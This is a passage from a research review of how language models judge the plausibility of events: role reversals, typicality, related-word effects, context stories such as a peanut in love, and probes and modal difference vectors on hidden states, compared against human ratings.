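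- **Clear failures.** "The craftsman taught the trainee" beat its reversal by 0.54 in the human ratings, but only one model preferred it. Only two preferred a principal scolding a child to a child scolding a principal, although the human gap was 0.61.

The models' errors on the six pairs where people had no clear preference account for little of the gap between models and people. Leaving out those pairs would raise the models' average accuracy on the animate-animate pairs from 0.78 to about 0.80, still far below that of people.

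The models also share errors. Most of the five failed on 18 animate-animate pairs, compared with about ten if each had made its mistakes independently. A majority vote of the five would get about 86 per cent of the pairs right, which is better than the average single model but worse than people, whose accuracy improves much more with averaging. The models learned from similar kinds of text, and some pairs are probably hard to learn from any of it.

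One reason seems to be that the models gave too little weight to the doer of the action. All five models failed on nine of the 395 pairs in DTFit. They scored a child drinking beer above a child drinking coke, a child crossing a river above a child crossing a park, and a policeman hitting a ball above a policeman hitting a demonstrator. People do drink beer, cross rivers and hit balls, so the object in each case goes well with the verb if one ignores the doer, but the doer is what makes these events unusual. People had a clear preference in most of these pairs, with gaps of up to 0.48, although the gap was only 0.07 for a magician reading a hand rather than a newspaper.

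In the arresting-the-criminal set, the models failed most clearly on "The professor is lecturing to the student". People rated it 0.84 higher than its reversal, nearly the full length of the scale, but only two of the five models scored it higher. The models also had trouble with sentences about a lawyer giving money to a beggar and a father tying his son's shoes. Rare words are unlikely to explain these errors.

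### Typical participants in an event

Each thematic fit rating concerns a single participant in an event. Researchers have long used several sets of these ratings, all from before 2010, to test computer programs. The sets include many nouns of intermediate typicality, so they test whether a model can grade typicality rather than only choose between two sentences.

The table shows the best rank correlation with people that Alshemali and colleagues found for four prompted models, next to the best result among seven older programs built for this task.

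| Human ratings | Items | Older programs | Llama 3.2 | Qwen 2.5 | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doers and undergoers (1998) | 1,444 | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| Tools (2001) | 248 | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Places (2001) | 277 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| Doers, undergoers and other participants (2006) | 414 | 0.59 | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.59 |

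GPT-4 Turbo beat the older programs by more than 0.2 on three of the four sets. The two open models, with 3 billion and about 7.6 billion parameters, mostly did worse than programs built years earlier. Each model's results come from the best of eight prompting methods, chosen on the same data, so they slightly overstate the models' performance. OpenAI's models may also have been trained on the published ratings, which nobody outside the company can check.

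GPT-4 Turbo showed no gain on the set from 2006, which is the set most like role reversal. Its raters judged the same noun and verb in different roles, so a model has to separate how well a noun suits the doer from how well it suits the undergoer. When asked directly for a number, GPT-4 Turbo reached a correlation of only 0.35, lower than any of the older programs. The correlation rose to 0.58 when the model first wrote example sentences and then reasoned step by step, and to 0.59 when it also answered in words instead of numbers. These results fit the difficulty with nannies and boys, but other differences between the sets could also explain them, and Alshemali and colleagues did not test whether the roles were the cause.

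A rank correlation can hide a disagreement in how the scores are distributed. People's ratings of tools were spread almost evenly over the scale. The prompted scores clustered near 0.1 and between 0.8 and 0.9, as though most tools were either wrong or right for the job. When the prompt included example sentences, almost all scores were above 0.8, probably because a fluent sentence about someone eating with an unusual tool makes the tool seem suitable.

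### Typical members of a category

People also find some members of a category more typical than others, such as a robin rather than a penguin as an example of a bird, or a chair rather than a vase as an example of furniture. *Do language models learn typicality judgments from text?* (Misra, Ettinger and Rayz, 2021) compared such judgements with the probabilities from several models, including BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. The human ratings came from 209 people in the 1970s and covered 565 items in ten categories.

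For each item, the researchers measured the probability of the category name at the end of a sentence, such as "bird" after "A robin is a". Because "bird" is the final word for every bird, the score isn't directly lowered when a word like "penguin" or "emu" is rare. The rank correlations with people were between 0.24 and 0.41. All the models gave higher probabilities to typical members than to atypical ones, but the difference was smaller than in people. A program that only counts sequences of up to five words in Wikipedia had the lowest correlation, but several of the neural models were only slightly higher, so some of the agreement comes from simple phrases that recur in text.

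In a second test, the models read that robins "can dax", an invented verb, and the researchers measured the probability of "All birds can dax". People are more willing to extend a new property to all birds from robins than from penguins. A model might assign the second sentence a high probability because it repeats "can dax", so the researchers statistically corrected for the probability of the same claim about an unrelated category. They also corrected for the effect of the first sentence's words in shuffled order. After these corrections, the correlations with human typicality were between 0.27 and 0.45. Larger models agreed better with people in the first test, except in one model family, but size made almost no difference in the second.

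Misra and colleagues conclude that text alone is not enough to learn typicality as people do. Their results support that for models from before 2021, all small by later standards, but are weak evidence of what a larger model could learn from more text. *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (2025) found a more encouraging result with Italian categories. It tested whether models recognize, for example, that a glass tumbler is a more typical kind of glass than a shot glass. The typical kind was the one that came to people's minds most readily. The models chose correctly more often when the two kinds differed more in how readily people named them, and did worse in categories where people could name many kinds. As with events, the models agreed best with people where people's own preferences were strongest.

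### Whether newer models have closed the gap

The 2024 study is the most direct retest, because it used the same reversals and DTFit pairs. Its best result on the animate-animate pairs was 0.84, from a prompted Mistral model. This matched the large MPT model, which has more than four times as many parameters, but was still well below the human score of 0.95. Kauf and colleagues lacked the resources to test larger models and thought these might do better.

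Models from 2025 and 2026 have been tested on other sentences. On the four-step sets of Baghel and colleagues, GPT-5.1 agreed with individual raters as well as they agreed with each other. These sets are a hard test of the difference between likely and unlikely events because the two middle steps are close together. On a scale from 1 (clearly plausible) to 4 (clearly implausible), the eight raters gave the four steps average ratings of 1.21, 1.89, 2.58 and 3.86. The two middle steps differ by 0.69, or 23 per cent of the length of the scale, whereas the nannies and boys differed by 38 per cent of the length of their scale.

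The best model's accuracy of 57 per cent on the "somewhat implausible" sentences resembles the old weakness with unlikely events, but it doesn't show that the model was worse than a typical person. People's average rating of these sentences was 2.58, about midway between "somewhat plausible" and "somewhat implausible".

This does not prove that the gap has closed. Language models wrote all the sentences, so the events may be easy for a model to judge, and rare words like "milliner" are unlikely to appear. The test had only 120 sentences and used an elaborate prompt. GPT-5.1 also matched single raters, which is an easier standard than the averages behind the human figure of 0.95. The models of 2023 may already have been close to that easier standard.

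The thematic fit results also suggest progress for prompted models, although GPT-4.1 did worse than the older GPT-4 Turbo on all four sets.

The evidence from raw probabilities is less clear. The models that Liu and colleagues tested made no errors, but the test pairs were probably easier than the reversals. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* tested 35 newer base models and still found them unreliable when an impossible event was paired with a possible but atypical one.

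The gap has probably narrowed for the strongest models when a researcher asks them for a judgement, but it is uncertain how much it has narrowed in the probabilities the models assign to sentences. Running a current open model on the 129 animate-animate pairs would take little computing time and would answer that question much more directly than the newer sentence sets can.

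## The effect of related words and context on model scores

A language model's probabilities depend partly on semantic relatedness, which is how strongly a word is associated with its context, whether or not it fits the event. For example, someone who pictures the event will find "The car was given a parking ticket by the explorer" odd but possible, because an explorer can write a parking ticket, though explorers seldom do. The same person will find the sentence impossible with "brake" in place of "explorer", because a brake can't write a ticket. But "brake" is more closely related to the context, since cars have brakes and texts about parking seldom mention explorers, so relatedness raises the probability of "brake" relative to "explorer".

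Earlier research had shown that models give a word a higher probability when related words come before it, and *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* gives two examples. BERT gives "pilot" a higher probability after "I wanted to become a" if the preceding text contains "airplane" rather than an unrelated word such as "table". After a passage about an art museum that ends with someone "waiting in a long", models give "painting" a higher probability than "toothbrush", although neither word makes sense there. This tendency usually improves predictions, because texts tend to stay on topic. But the people and things in a typical event are mostly related to the topic too, so a model that had learned only which words occur together would pass many plausibility tests.

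### Impossible sentences with related words

*Not quite Sherlock Holmes* separated possibility, typicality and relatedness by giving the same sentence several endings. In one example, the cure for a disease was discovered by the doctor (typical), the patient (unlikely, related), the guest (unlikely, unrelated), the medication (impossible, related) or the stamp (impossible, unrelated). In the parking-ticket sentence, the explorer is unlikely and unrelated, and the brake is impossible but related.

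The English sentences came from an earlier experiment with human readers and gave 154 pairs for each comparison. A Mandarin set gave 57 pairs per comparison and varied the verb instead of the noun. In one item, a student solves, hangs, baffles or restrains a maths problem. "Baffles" makes the sentence implausible, but it is closely related to the context because maths problems often baffle students.

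The researchers compared the probabilities of the two sentences in each pair. They report testing 35 models, all base models, but their appendix has scores for 40, including Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Mistral NeMo. The 40 models have between 135 million and 14 billion parameters. The table shows the average accuracy of all 40 in English and of the 25 also tested in Mandarin. The words in the table are from the English example. The Mandarin set had no endings that were unlikely but related.

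| Word that should win | Competing word | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|---|
| doctor (typical, related) | stamp (impossible, unrelated) | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| doctor (typical, related) | medication (impossible, related) | 0.93 | 0.81 |
| doctor (typical, related) | guest (unlikely, unrelated) | 0.98 | – |
| doctor (typical, related) | patient (unlikely, related) | 0.83 | – |
| patient (unlikely, related) | stamp (impossible, unrelated) | 0.95 | – |
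| patient (unlikely, related) | medication (impossible, related) | 0.75 | – |
| guest (unlikely, unrelated) | stamp (impossible, unrelated) | 0.78 | 0.55 |
| guest (unlikely, unrelated) | medication (impossible, related) | 0.32 | 0.34 |

When the possible event was typical, the models nearly always ranked it above the impossible one, as they did with teachers and laptops. They did worse when the word in the impossible sentence was related to the topic, and worst when the word in the possible sentence was also unrelated. On the guest-and-medication pairs, every model's accuracy in English was below the 0.50 expected from guessing, ranging from 0.17 to 0.43, so the models usually gave the impossible sentence the higher probability. The best Mandarin result on these pairs was exactly 0.50.

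Accuracy was 0.95 on the patient-and-stamp pairs and 0.32 on the guest-and-medication pairs, although both compare an unlikely event with an impossible one. Testing only pairs like patient and stamp would have suggested that the models could tell the unlikely from the impossible almost perfectly. The fairest estimate probably comes from pairs in which both words are related or both are unrelated. On these pairs, the models were right about three quarters of the time in English, so they had learned something about possibility beyond the topic. In Mandarin, their accuracy was 0.55, barely better than guessing.

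### Separating relatedness from frequency

Related and unrelated words may also differ in how common they are. The researchers therefore fitted a logistic regression to the models' answers on the English pairs, with six predictors:

log odds(correct) = a + b₁ R(possible) + b₂ R(impossible) + b₃ T(possible) + b₄ T(impossible) + b₅ F(possible) + b₆ F(impossible) + adjustments for the model and the sentence.

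R is how related the word is to its context, as measured by an older program that compares the texts in which words occur. T is typicality, measured by human plausibility ratings, and F is frequency. Each of the six predictors had a significant effect in the expected direction when the regression included the other five.

Relatedness therefore matters even after a correction for frequency. But the regression fit worsened most when the researchers left out one of the frequency predictors. The test statistic was 394 for the frequency of the possible word and 303 for that of the impossible word, compared with 176 and 198 for relatedness. These results show that researchers studying relatedness need to account for frequency, but not that frequency matters more in general, because the statistics depend on how much each property varies in the sentences.

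### Larger models and longer training

The researchers tested whether larger models, which generally predict text better, make the mistake with the brake less often. They used Pythia, a family of open models released with versions from many stages of training, and tested ten sizes, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, at 20 stages each. Accuracy on the guest-and-medication comparison never rose above chance. On the other comparisons, accuracy generally improved with training, and the larger models ended up with the best scores.

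During training, the accuracy of the Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters rose from 0.43 to 0.90 on the doctor-and-medication pairs but fell from 0.46 to 0.25 on the guest-and-medication pairs. The researchers suggest that models rely more on relatedness as they see more text, and that the problem could get worse as training data grow.

The evidence that scores decline with size is mixed in the other model families. Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters scored 0.17, far below the 0.41 of the older Gemma with 7 billion, and the smaller BLOOM models scored higher than the larger ones. But the five sizes of Qwen2.5, from half a billion to 14 billion parameters, all scored between 0.34 and 0.40 with no trend, and the larger of two OLMo 2 models scored slightly higher than the smaller. The safest conclusion is that size doesn't help within this range. Models with hundreds of billions of parameters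 might behave differently.

The study is also limited because all its impossible sentences give something inanimate a role that requires a living being. A single model's accuracy has a margin of error of about 7 points in English and 12 in Mandarin. The researchers ended each sentence with a full stop because a sentence about a brake could otherwise be the beginning of one about a brake inspector. People rated the impossible English sentences less plausible than the possible ones, but there were no such ratings for the Mandarin set.

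The results also cover only the probabilities that base models assign. A current chatbot would presumably answer correctly if asked whether a brake can write a parking ticket, and base models' internal representations separate these sentences by plausibility better than their probabilities do.

### Objects that can or can't serve a purpose

Events can be impossible for reasons other than animacy. In *Distributional Semantics Still Can't Account for Affordances*, Jones, Chang and colleagues (2022) tested whether models know what people can use an object for, using 18 short scenarios from a study published in 2000. In one, Erik has waded barefoot in a lake and dries his feet with his towel, his shirt or his glasses. In another, Marissa has forgotten her pillow on a camping trip and fills an old sweater with clothes, leaves or water.

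A sweater filled with leaves would make a poor pillow, and one filled with water wouldn't work at all. Few texts describe either, so a model can't have just memorized the answer. It has to combine what it has learned about leaves, water and sweaters. It also can't identify the usable object by how related it is to the rest of the text, because the researchers who wrote the scenarios used a program to choose usable and unusable objects that were equally unrelated to it.

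Jones and colleagues used BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-3 to compute the surprisal of the objects. Only GPT-3 had significantly higher surprisal for objects like the glasses than for objects like the shirt. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and the other two have about 340 million each, which may explain the difference. But there were only 18 scenarios, so a small effect in BERT or RoBERTa could easily have gone undetected.

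The researchers then asked students to rate how sensible the scenarios were, from 1 (virtual nonsense) to 7 (completely sensible). Each student saw only one version of each scenario, and 123 students remained after exclusions. They rated the towel versions above the shirt versions, and the shirt versions far above the glasses versions. GPT-3's surprisal explained 13 per cent of the variance in ratings of the shirt and glasses versions, while whether the object was usable explained 34 per cent on its own. GPT-3 showed no significant difference between the towel and shirt versions.

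GPT-3 thus captured part of a distinction that people make easily, in a test where relatedness could neither help nor mislead it. The study reports that the averages differed but not how often GPT-3 ranked an individual pair correctly, so the result is hard to compare with the accuracy of 0.78 that the newer and much smaller models reached when both words were unrelated to the topic. GPT-3 also dates from 2020, so its result is little evidence of how current models would rate something like a sweater full of water.

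### Stories in which peanuts fall in love

The implausible events discussed so far would be implausible in almost any text, but a story can make such events plausible by setting its own rules. In *When Peanuts Fall in Love*, Nieuwland and Van Berkum (2006) played Dutch students short spoken stories and measured the N400, which is larger for less expected words. In one story, a psychotherapist treats either a sailor or a yacht with emotional problems. At its first mention, "yacht" produced a larger N400 than "sailor". By the third sentence, this difference had disappeared.

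By then the listeners had already heard "yacht" twice, so repetition might explain the change. The researchers ran a second experiment with 42 students, who had not already heard the key word in the story. In one story, a woman sees a peanut dancing and singing about a girl he has just met. The listeners then heard either that the peanut was salted or that it was in love. "Salted" produced the larger N400, although it is an ordinary description of a peanut. Nieuwland and Van Berkum concluded that a story can immediately override what people know about the real world. Almost all the listeners said they had imagined the objects as cartoon characters.

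Michaelov, Coulson and Bergen (2023), in *Can Peanuts Fall in Love with Distributional Semantics?*, gave the 60 Dutch stories to six Dutch language models and compared the surprisal of "in love" and "salted" with and without the preceding story. Without the story, "in love" had higher surprisal than "salted" in all six models. With it, the gap shrank or vanished in every model, and in two versions of GPT-2 it reversed significantly, as it had in people.

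This might suggest that the models update some representation of the peanut. But the researchers also tried a much simpler method based on word vectors. A word vector is a list of numbers that summarizes the company a word keeps in texts. The distance between the final word, with vector a, and the average b of the words before it is

distance = 1 − (a · b) / (|a| |b|).

This calculation ignores word order and does not represent who did what. Yet in all three sets of vectors the story shifted the distances in favour of "in love", and in two sets "in love" was significantly closer to the text than "salted" was. This is probably because the story contains words such as "singing", "girl" and "crazy", which are much more closely related to love than to salt. A method that only measures relatedness therefore reproduced the human pattern more fully than four of the six language models.

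The human result may also partly reflect relatedness, since related words reduced the N400 in the snowman experiment even when they made no sense. Michaelov and colleagues do not conclude that people rely on word association alone. They compared only average patterns and did not test how well the distances predict the brain's response to individual words.

### A single verb as context

Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2023), in *When Language Models Fall in Love*, repeated the experiments in English with ten GPT-2, OPT and LLaMA models of 117 million to 30 billion parameters. After a story about a talking diamond, "foolish" had lower surprisal than "valuable" in all ten models. In the larger models this held for over 90 per cent of the stories. In stories like the one about the yacht, the surprisal of the object fell steeply after its first mention. At the third mention, it was still significantly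 higher than the surprisal of a person in most of the models. Only the largest models matched the human listeners, in whom the difference had vanished.

Long stories give a model many related words to exploit, so the researchers also wrote 10,000 sentence beginnings with a single clue, such as "The chair spoke and began to". They compared a model's predictions for the next word (O) with its predictions after "The chair began to" (I) and after a beginning about a human, such as "The woman began to" (A). The measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for the human version is

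D(A‖O) = Σ A(w) × log [A(w) / O(w)],

where the sum runs over all words w that could come next. It is zero when the two sets of predictions are identical and grows as they move apart.

In all ten models, adding the verb brought the predictions for the chair closer to those for a human. In the OPT models, and slightly in the LLaMA models, the predictions for a speaking chair were closer to those for a human than to those for an ordinary chair. The effect varied a lot between sentences. After "The kilt commented and started to", likely continuations included "walk" and "laugh". After "The telephone sighed and began to", the most likely continuation was "ring".

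One verb is a much weaker cue than a whole story, so this is better evidence that models adapt to an unusual event. It still doesn't rule out association, because texts use "commented" almost entirely of people, who sometimes go on to laugh. Hanna and colleagues say that tests of behaviour can't show how the models adapt.

### A girl with a beak

A strange sentence can also become reasonable after an ordinary one. Kauf and colleagues (2024) used 100 items from an earlier experiment with human listeners. For example, "The girl had a little beak" is implausible on its own, but not after "The girl dressed up as a canary for Halloween." It is still just as implausible after "Anna was definitely a very cute child." In a control version, a bird has the beak.

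The researchers tested the same six base and tuned models that they had tested on the role reversals. They defined three measures, each the share of items in which one probability was higher than another. They scored either the important word (here "beak") or the whole sentence. The table gives the lowest and highest results among the six models.

| Measure | What should be more probable | Word | Sentence |
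|---|---|---|---|
| General plausibility | The bird's beak rather than the girl's, with no context | 0.90 to 0.98 | 0.90 to 0.94 |
| Context-dependent plausibility | The girl's beak after the Halloween sentence rather than with no context | 0.93 to 0.95 | 0.92 to 1.00 |
| Context sensitivity | The girl's beak after the Halloween sentence rather than after the one about a cute child | 0.90 to 0.99 | 0.76 to 0.84 |

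The models did well on every measure when the researchers scored only the target word, but noticeably worse on context sensitivity when they scored the whole sentence. After "beak", the target sentence continues "and a bright yellow tail", and the models quickly adjust their predictions to a birdlike girl. The words after "beak" sometimes had higher probabilities in the cute-child version than in the Halloween version, which partly cancelled the difference at "beak". A researcher who scores only whole sentences could therefore miss a model's response to the odd word.

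The other two measures also have weaknesses. Almost any preceding sentence about a girl makes "The girl" more probable than it is at the start of a text, which may be why four of the six models scored a perfect 1.00 on context-dependent plausibility for whole sentences. The Halloween sentence, unlike the cute-child sentence, mentions a canary. "Beak" is related to "canary", so the models could score well without understanding that the girl is wearing a costume. A context such as "The girl fed a canary" would test this, since it mentions the bird but gives the girl no reason to have a beak.

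Kauf and colleagues also compared the models with people's judgements of whether each sentence made sense, either to the person judging, who knew the context, or to another listener who hadn't heard it. The researchers rescaled the scores for the three versions of each item and converted the distance between the human and model scores into a similarity with a maximum of 1. The similarity was between 0.40 and 0.51 when the model and the people had the same information, and between 0.30 and 0.40 when only one side had the context. The difference was significant for all six models, so their probabilities shifted with context in roughly the way people's judgements did.

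The researchers call the match remarkable, which seems too strong for similarities of about one half. Asking the models whether each sentence made sense gave lower similarities, at most 0.30 and close to zero for the base models. The tuned models' answers broadly followed the human pattern, but they were less likely than people to accept the girl in costume when given the context.

### What a study must control

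A model can get most of these tests right by tracking the topic, so a high accuracy alone doesn't show that it knows about events. None of the studies described here controls for everything that could mislead a researcher. A study that aims to credit a model with event knowledge should meet the following conditions:

- Some of its possible events are unlikely. If every possible event is typical, the model may simply be choosing the more familiar sentence.
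- It measures how related each word is to its context, and includes pairs in which the related word is the wrong one. Pairs with equally related words show what a model can do when the topic gives no help.
- The competing words are similar in frequency and in number of tokens, or the analysis corrects for both.
- In tests of context, a second context mentions the same things without making the event reasonable, like the girl who feeds the canary.
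- A simple method such as word vectors gets the same test. If it succeeds too, the result says little about events.
- The impossible sentences break more than one kind of rule. A model that has learned that brakes don't write tickets may still accept a sweater full of water as a pillow.
- People rate the same sentences in the same contexts, and the instructions tell them whether to judge by the rules of the story or by those of the real world. By the usual definition of plausibility, a peanut in love deserves the lowest rating however well the story has prepared for it.

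## Impossible and nonsensical events, and what models represent internally

Most of the impossible sentences in the earlier tests give an inanimate thing a role that only a living being can fill. Other events are impossible because they break a law of nature, and some descriptions make no sense in any world. In *Shades of Zero*, Hu and colleagues tested how people and language models treat such cases. They wrote 70 sentence beginnings with four endings each. For example, baking a cake inside a freezer is impossible, while baking one inside a sigh is inconceivable.

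### Sorting events and rating them

In the first experiment, 149 people sorted the sentences into probable, improbable, impossible and nonsense. The table shows how often they chose the label the researchers intended.

| Kind of event | Example | People who chose the intended label |
|---|---|---|
| Probable | Chilling a drink using ice | 96% |
| Improbable | Chilling a drink using snow | 55% |
| Impossible | Chilling a drink using fire | 63% |
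| Inconceivable | Chilling a drink using yesterday | 83% |

People clearly told impossible events from inconceivable ones. Each person chose only one label per sentence, so if people had answered the same way about both kinds of event, the rates of correct labelling could not have added up to more than 100 per cent. The rates were 63 and 83 per cent, which add up to 146. The sum for improbable and impossible events was only 118, so people found those two the hardest to tell apart.

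In the second experiment, 50 people gave the near-zero likelihood ratings mentioned earlier. Impossible events averaged 5.0 out of 100 and inconceivable events 4.2, which is not a significant difference. People evidently find a cake inside a sigh stranger than a cake inside a freezer, but not less likely. That is reasonable, since any event that can't happen has zero probability, whatever the reason.

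The third experiment measured the surprisal of the same sentences in several language models. Average surprisal rose at each step from probable to improbable to impossible to inconceivable events. Sentences with higher surprisal had lower human ratings, with correlations of 0.60 to 0.68 in strength for the neural models and 0.22 for an n-gram model, which only counts short sequences of words. Hu and colleagues estimated that the four kinds of sentence occur about equally often in large collections of text, so the neural models are unlikely to have relied on how often they had seen the sentences.

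The models thus spread out events that people rate alike. One reason is that surprisal is logarithmic, so it keeps growing as a probability approaches zero. If a model gives "fire" a probability of one in 100,000 after "Someone chilled the drink using", and gives "yesterday" a probability of one in 100 million, the surprisals are 11.5 and 18.4. A person who put the same two probabilities on a scale from 0 to 100 would place both at 0.

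The models distinguish impossible events from nonsensical ones. People make the same distinction when they sort events but not when they rate likelihood, so whether models and people disagree depends on which human answers a researcher uses. A study that compares surprisal with ratings will report a lower correlation if it includes many nonsensical sentences, even if the models treat those sentences sensibly.

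Hu and colleagues leave open whether people place inconceivable events further along the same scale as impossible ones or treat them as different in kind. Surprisal can't settle the question because it puts every sentence on a single scale, whatever is wrong with the sentence.

That scale also mixes nonsense with bad grammar. Hu and colleagues included ungrammatical endings as a baseline because they expected models to give them low probabilities, but models can give nonsense even lower ones. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (Leivada, Montero and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary sentences with several kinds of defective ones in eight models. Sentences with an odd meaning consistently had higher surprisal than ungrammatical ones, while sentences that were merely odd things to say had about the same surprisal. High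 surprisal shows that a sentence is unexpected, but not whether the cause is the event, the grammar or the choice of words. To find out whether a model separates these causes, researchers have to look at its internal computations.

### Reading plausibility from hidden states

For every token, each layer of a language model produces a list of numbers called a hidden state. The list has 1,024 numbers in the version of BERT that Kauf and colleagues tested and 4,096 in GPT-J. Each layer works from the hidden states of the layer before it, and the model turns the last layer's states into probabilities. A probe is a simple classifier trained to detect a property of a sentence, such as its plausibility, from the hidden states.

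Kauf and colleagues trained a separate probe for each layer. It computes

P(plausible) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b)),

where h is the hidden state of a token that stands for the whole sentence, and the weights w and the constant b come from training on labelled sentences. The researchers always put the two versions of a sentence together, either among the training sentences or among the test sentences. As a ceiling, they trained the same kind of classifier on the average human ratings instead of hidden states.

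On sentences like the one about the teacher and the laptop, the probes reached the ceiling in the late layers. On sentences like the one about the nanny and the boy, they beat chance only from later layers and mostly stayed below the ceiling, except in some middle layers of MPT. The gap between impossible and unlikely events therefore appears in the models' internal representations as well as in their probabilities.

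Probes trained on the laptop sentences also did worse when tested on the nanny sentences. Kauf and colleagues attribute this to selectional restrictions, the requirements that a verb places on its participants, such as that a buyer must be alive. A probe can classify all the laptop sentences by detecting broken requirements, but a boy tutoring a nanny doesn't break any. Probes trained on the nanny sentences did about equally well on both kinds, though not as well as probes trained on both.

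A similar problem arose with active and passive sentences. Probes trained on one type did much worse on the other, and in the early layers they did worse than guessing. This can happen when a probe relies on a cue that reverses in the test sentences. The plausible active sentence begins with the teacher, but the plausible passive sentence begins with the laptop, so a probe that had learned to treat a person at the beginning as a sign of plausibility would be wrong about most passive sentences. Probes trained on both types did as well as probes trained and tested on only one. The late layers must therefore contain information about plausibility that doesn't depend on word order alone, but a probe learns to use it only if the training sentences rule out the easier cue.

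### Modal difference vectors

In *Is This Just Fantasy?*, Michael Lepori and colleagues applied a simpler method to more kinds of event. They call the result a modal difference vector, because philosophers use "modal" for questions about what could or must be the case. They compute the vector for probable and impossible events, for example, in the following steps.

1. Give the model the probable and the impossible version of a sentence separately, and record the hidden state at the final full stop in a certain layer.
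2. Subtract the impossible sentence's state from the probable one's.
3. Repeat this for all the pairs and average the differences.
4. For a new pair of sentences, multiply each hidden state by the average difference, number by number, and add up the products. The sentence with the higher total counts as the probable one.

In a formula, with n pairs of hidden states h⁺ and h⁻, the vector is

v = (1/n) Σ (h⁺ᵢ − h⁻ᵢ),

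and the score of a new sentence with state h is h · v.

Suppose hidden states had only two numbers. The states for a cake in an oven and a cake in a freezer are (4, 1) and (1, 2), and those for a drink with ice and a drink with fire are (3, 2) and (2, 3). The differences are (3, −1) and (1, −1), and their average is (2, −1). A sentence's score is the dot product of its state with this average. If a new pair of sentences has the states (5, 3) and (4, 4), their scores are 7 and 4, so the method picks the first sentence as the probable one.

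The researchers used the sentences from *Shades of Zero* to build a vector for each of the six pairs among the four kinds of event. They chose the layer for each vector by repeatedly holding out a fifth of the sentences for testing. Then they applied the vectors to three other sentence sets in eleven open models, from the smallest GPT-2 to an OLMo 2 model with 13 billion parameters. The first set has biologically impossible events, such as someone being born with two wings. The second has the pairs with misleading related words, including the parking-ticket sentence and sentences in which a traveller or a microscope funds scientific research. The third has the role reversals.

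Lepori and colleagues class a laptop that buys a teacher as inconceivable, because the sentence breaks a requirement of the verb. Kauf and colleagues call the same event impossible. The label "inconceivable" is debatable, since Dutch listeners who heard about a peanut in love had little trouble conceiving of it. The choice of labels affects the comparison because a vector is scored as correct only when it matches them.

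In the five models with at least 2 billion parameters, the vectors matched or beat sentence probability on average for every pair of kinds in the new sets, sometimes by a wide margin. They also beat two controls, one using random directions and the other using principal components, the directions along which the hidden states vary most when the model processes ordinary text.

On the hardest pairs, the modal difference vectors had an advantage because only they reliably handled both the role reversals and the microscope sentences. Probabilities handled the role reversals well but systematically favoured the microscope over the traveller. Principal components did well on the microscope sentences but less well on the reversals.

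A likely explanation is that averaging over many pairs largely cancels the other influences on a sentence's probability, such as its topic, because they vary from pair to pair. The difference between possible and impossible events recurs in every pair, so it remains in the average.

The comparison also favours the vectors, because they come from labelled examples and a layer chosen for its results, while the sum of log probabilities uses no labels. The control with principal components is fairer in this respect, because the researchers used the same labels to choose its layer and component.

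In the six models with fewer than 2 billion parameters, the vectors did worse than in the larger models, and they did worse than probability at telling probable from inconceivable events. The inconceivable sentences in *Shades of Zero* put an abstract thing, such as a sigh, where the verb needs a concrete one, whereas those in the test sets put an inanimate thing where the verb needs a living being. The small models apparently have no single direction that covers both kinds of error.

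Research on grammar has found a similar effect of model size. Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, built vectors in almost the same way from grammatical and ungrammatical sentences in 25 models. In the small models, comparing probabilities identified the grammatical sentence of a pair more often than comparing vector scores did, by up to 13 percentage points. In the largest models, comparing vector scores was more accurate, by up to 7 points.

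### The order in which the distinctions appear

Lepori and colleagues also used the *Shades of Zero* sentences to find out when each distinction becomes available. They compared models of different sizes, the successive layers within a model, and versions of OLMo 2 with 7 billion parameters saved during training. The order was the same in all three comparisons:

1. inconceivable events as opposed to all the others;
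2. probable as opposed to impossible events;
3. probable as opposed to improbable events;
4. improbable as opposed to impossible events.

The distinction between inconceivable and impossible events is among the earliest to emerge in models, even though people rate the two as equally unlikely. If only differences in likelihood mattered, it should be among the last. Lepori and colleagues suggest that models use violations of selectional restrictions, and that these limits on which kinds of words fit together leave clear traces in text. People write about baking things inside ovens, tins and kitchens, which are all places or containers, so even a weak model could learn that "sigh" is the wrong kind of word there.

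The distinction between improbable and impossible events is the last to emerge in the models, and people also sorted these events least clearly. Earlier developmental research found that young children struggle with the distinction too, but this doesn't show that models and children learn it in the same way. A child may call an event impossible because they can't imagine how it would happen, whereas a model may have been trained on few texts that mention it. Any learner would also pick up the distinction late if the sentences themselves differed only slightly.

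Hu and colleagues had already found the same order in surprisal during training, so the hidden states add little on this point. But surprisal separated the four kinds about equally well in small and large models, while the vectors improved with model size, especially beyond 2 billion parameters.

The order comes from sentences without misleading related words. In *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, longer training made one model's probabilities less accurate when such words were present. Nobody has yet used those harder pairs to trace the vectors through training and see whether the hidden states keep improving while the probabilities get worse.

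### Predicting how people split

Researchers assigned the labels in these tests, but people often disagree about whether something is possible. To predict these disagreements, Lepori and colleagues scored each sentence on three vectors: probable–improbable, improbable–impossible and impossible–inconceivable. They fitted a logistic regression to predict from these scores what share of people would choose each answer, and tested it on sentences left out of the fitting.

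The human answers came from three studies. In the first, people sorted the *Shades of Zero* sentences into the four kinds; in the second, adults judged whether events were possible or impossible; and in the third, people judged whether sentences were total nonsense. The table shows some examples from the second study, with predictions based on Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model.

| Someone is about to … | Share of people who said "possible" | Predicted from the vectors | Predicted from sentence probability |
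|---|---|---|---|
| clean a car | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| clean a road | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.62 |
| clean a cloud | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.57 |
| stay awake for 5 hours | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.59 |
| stay awake for 5 days | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| stay awake for 5 years | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.60 |

In these examples, predictions from the vectors are off by 0.08 on average, and predictions from probability by 0.37. Probability barely distinguishes the sentences. The vectors put five days between five hours and five years, and people were almost evenly split about five days. The examples are a selection, but the vectors also did better on every measure across the three studies, including predicting which sentences people would disagree about.

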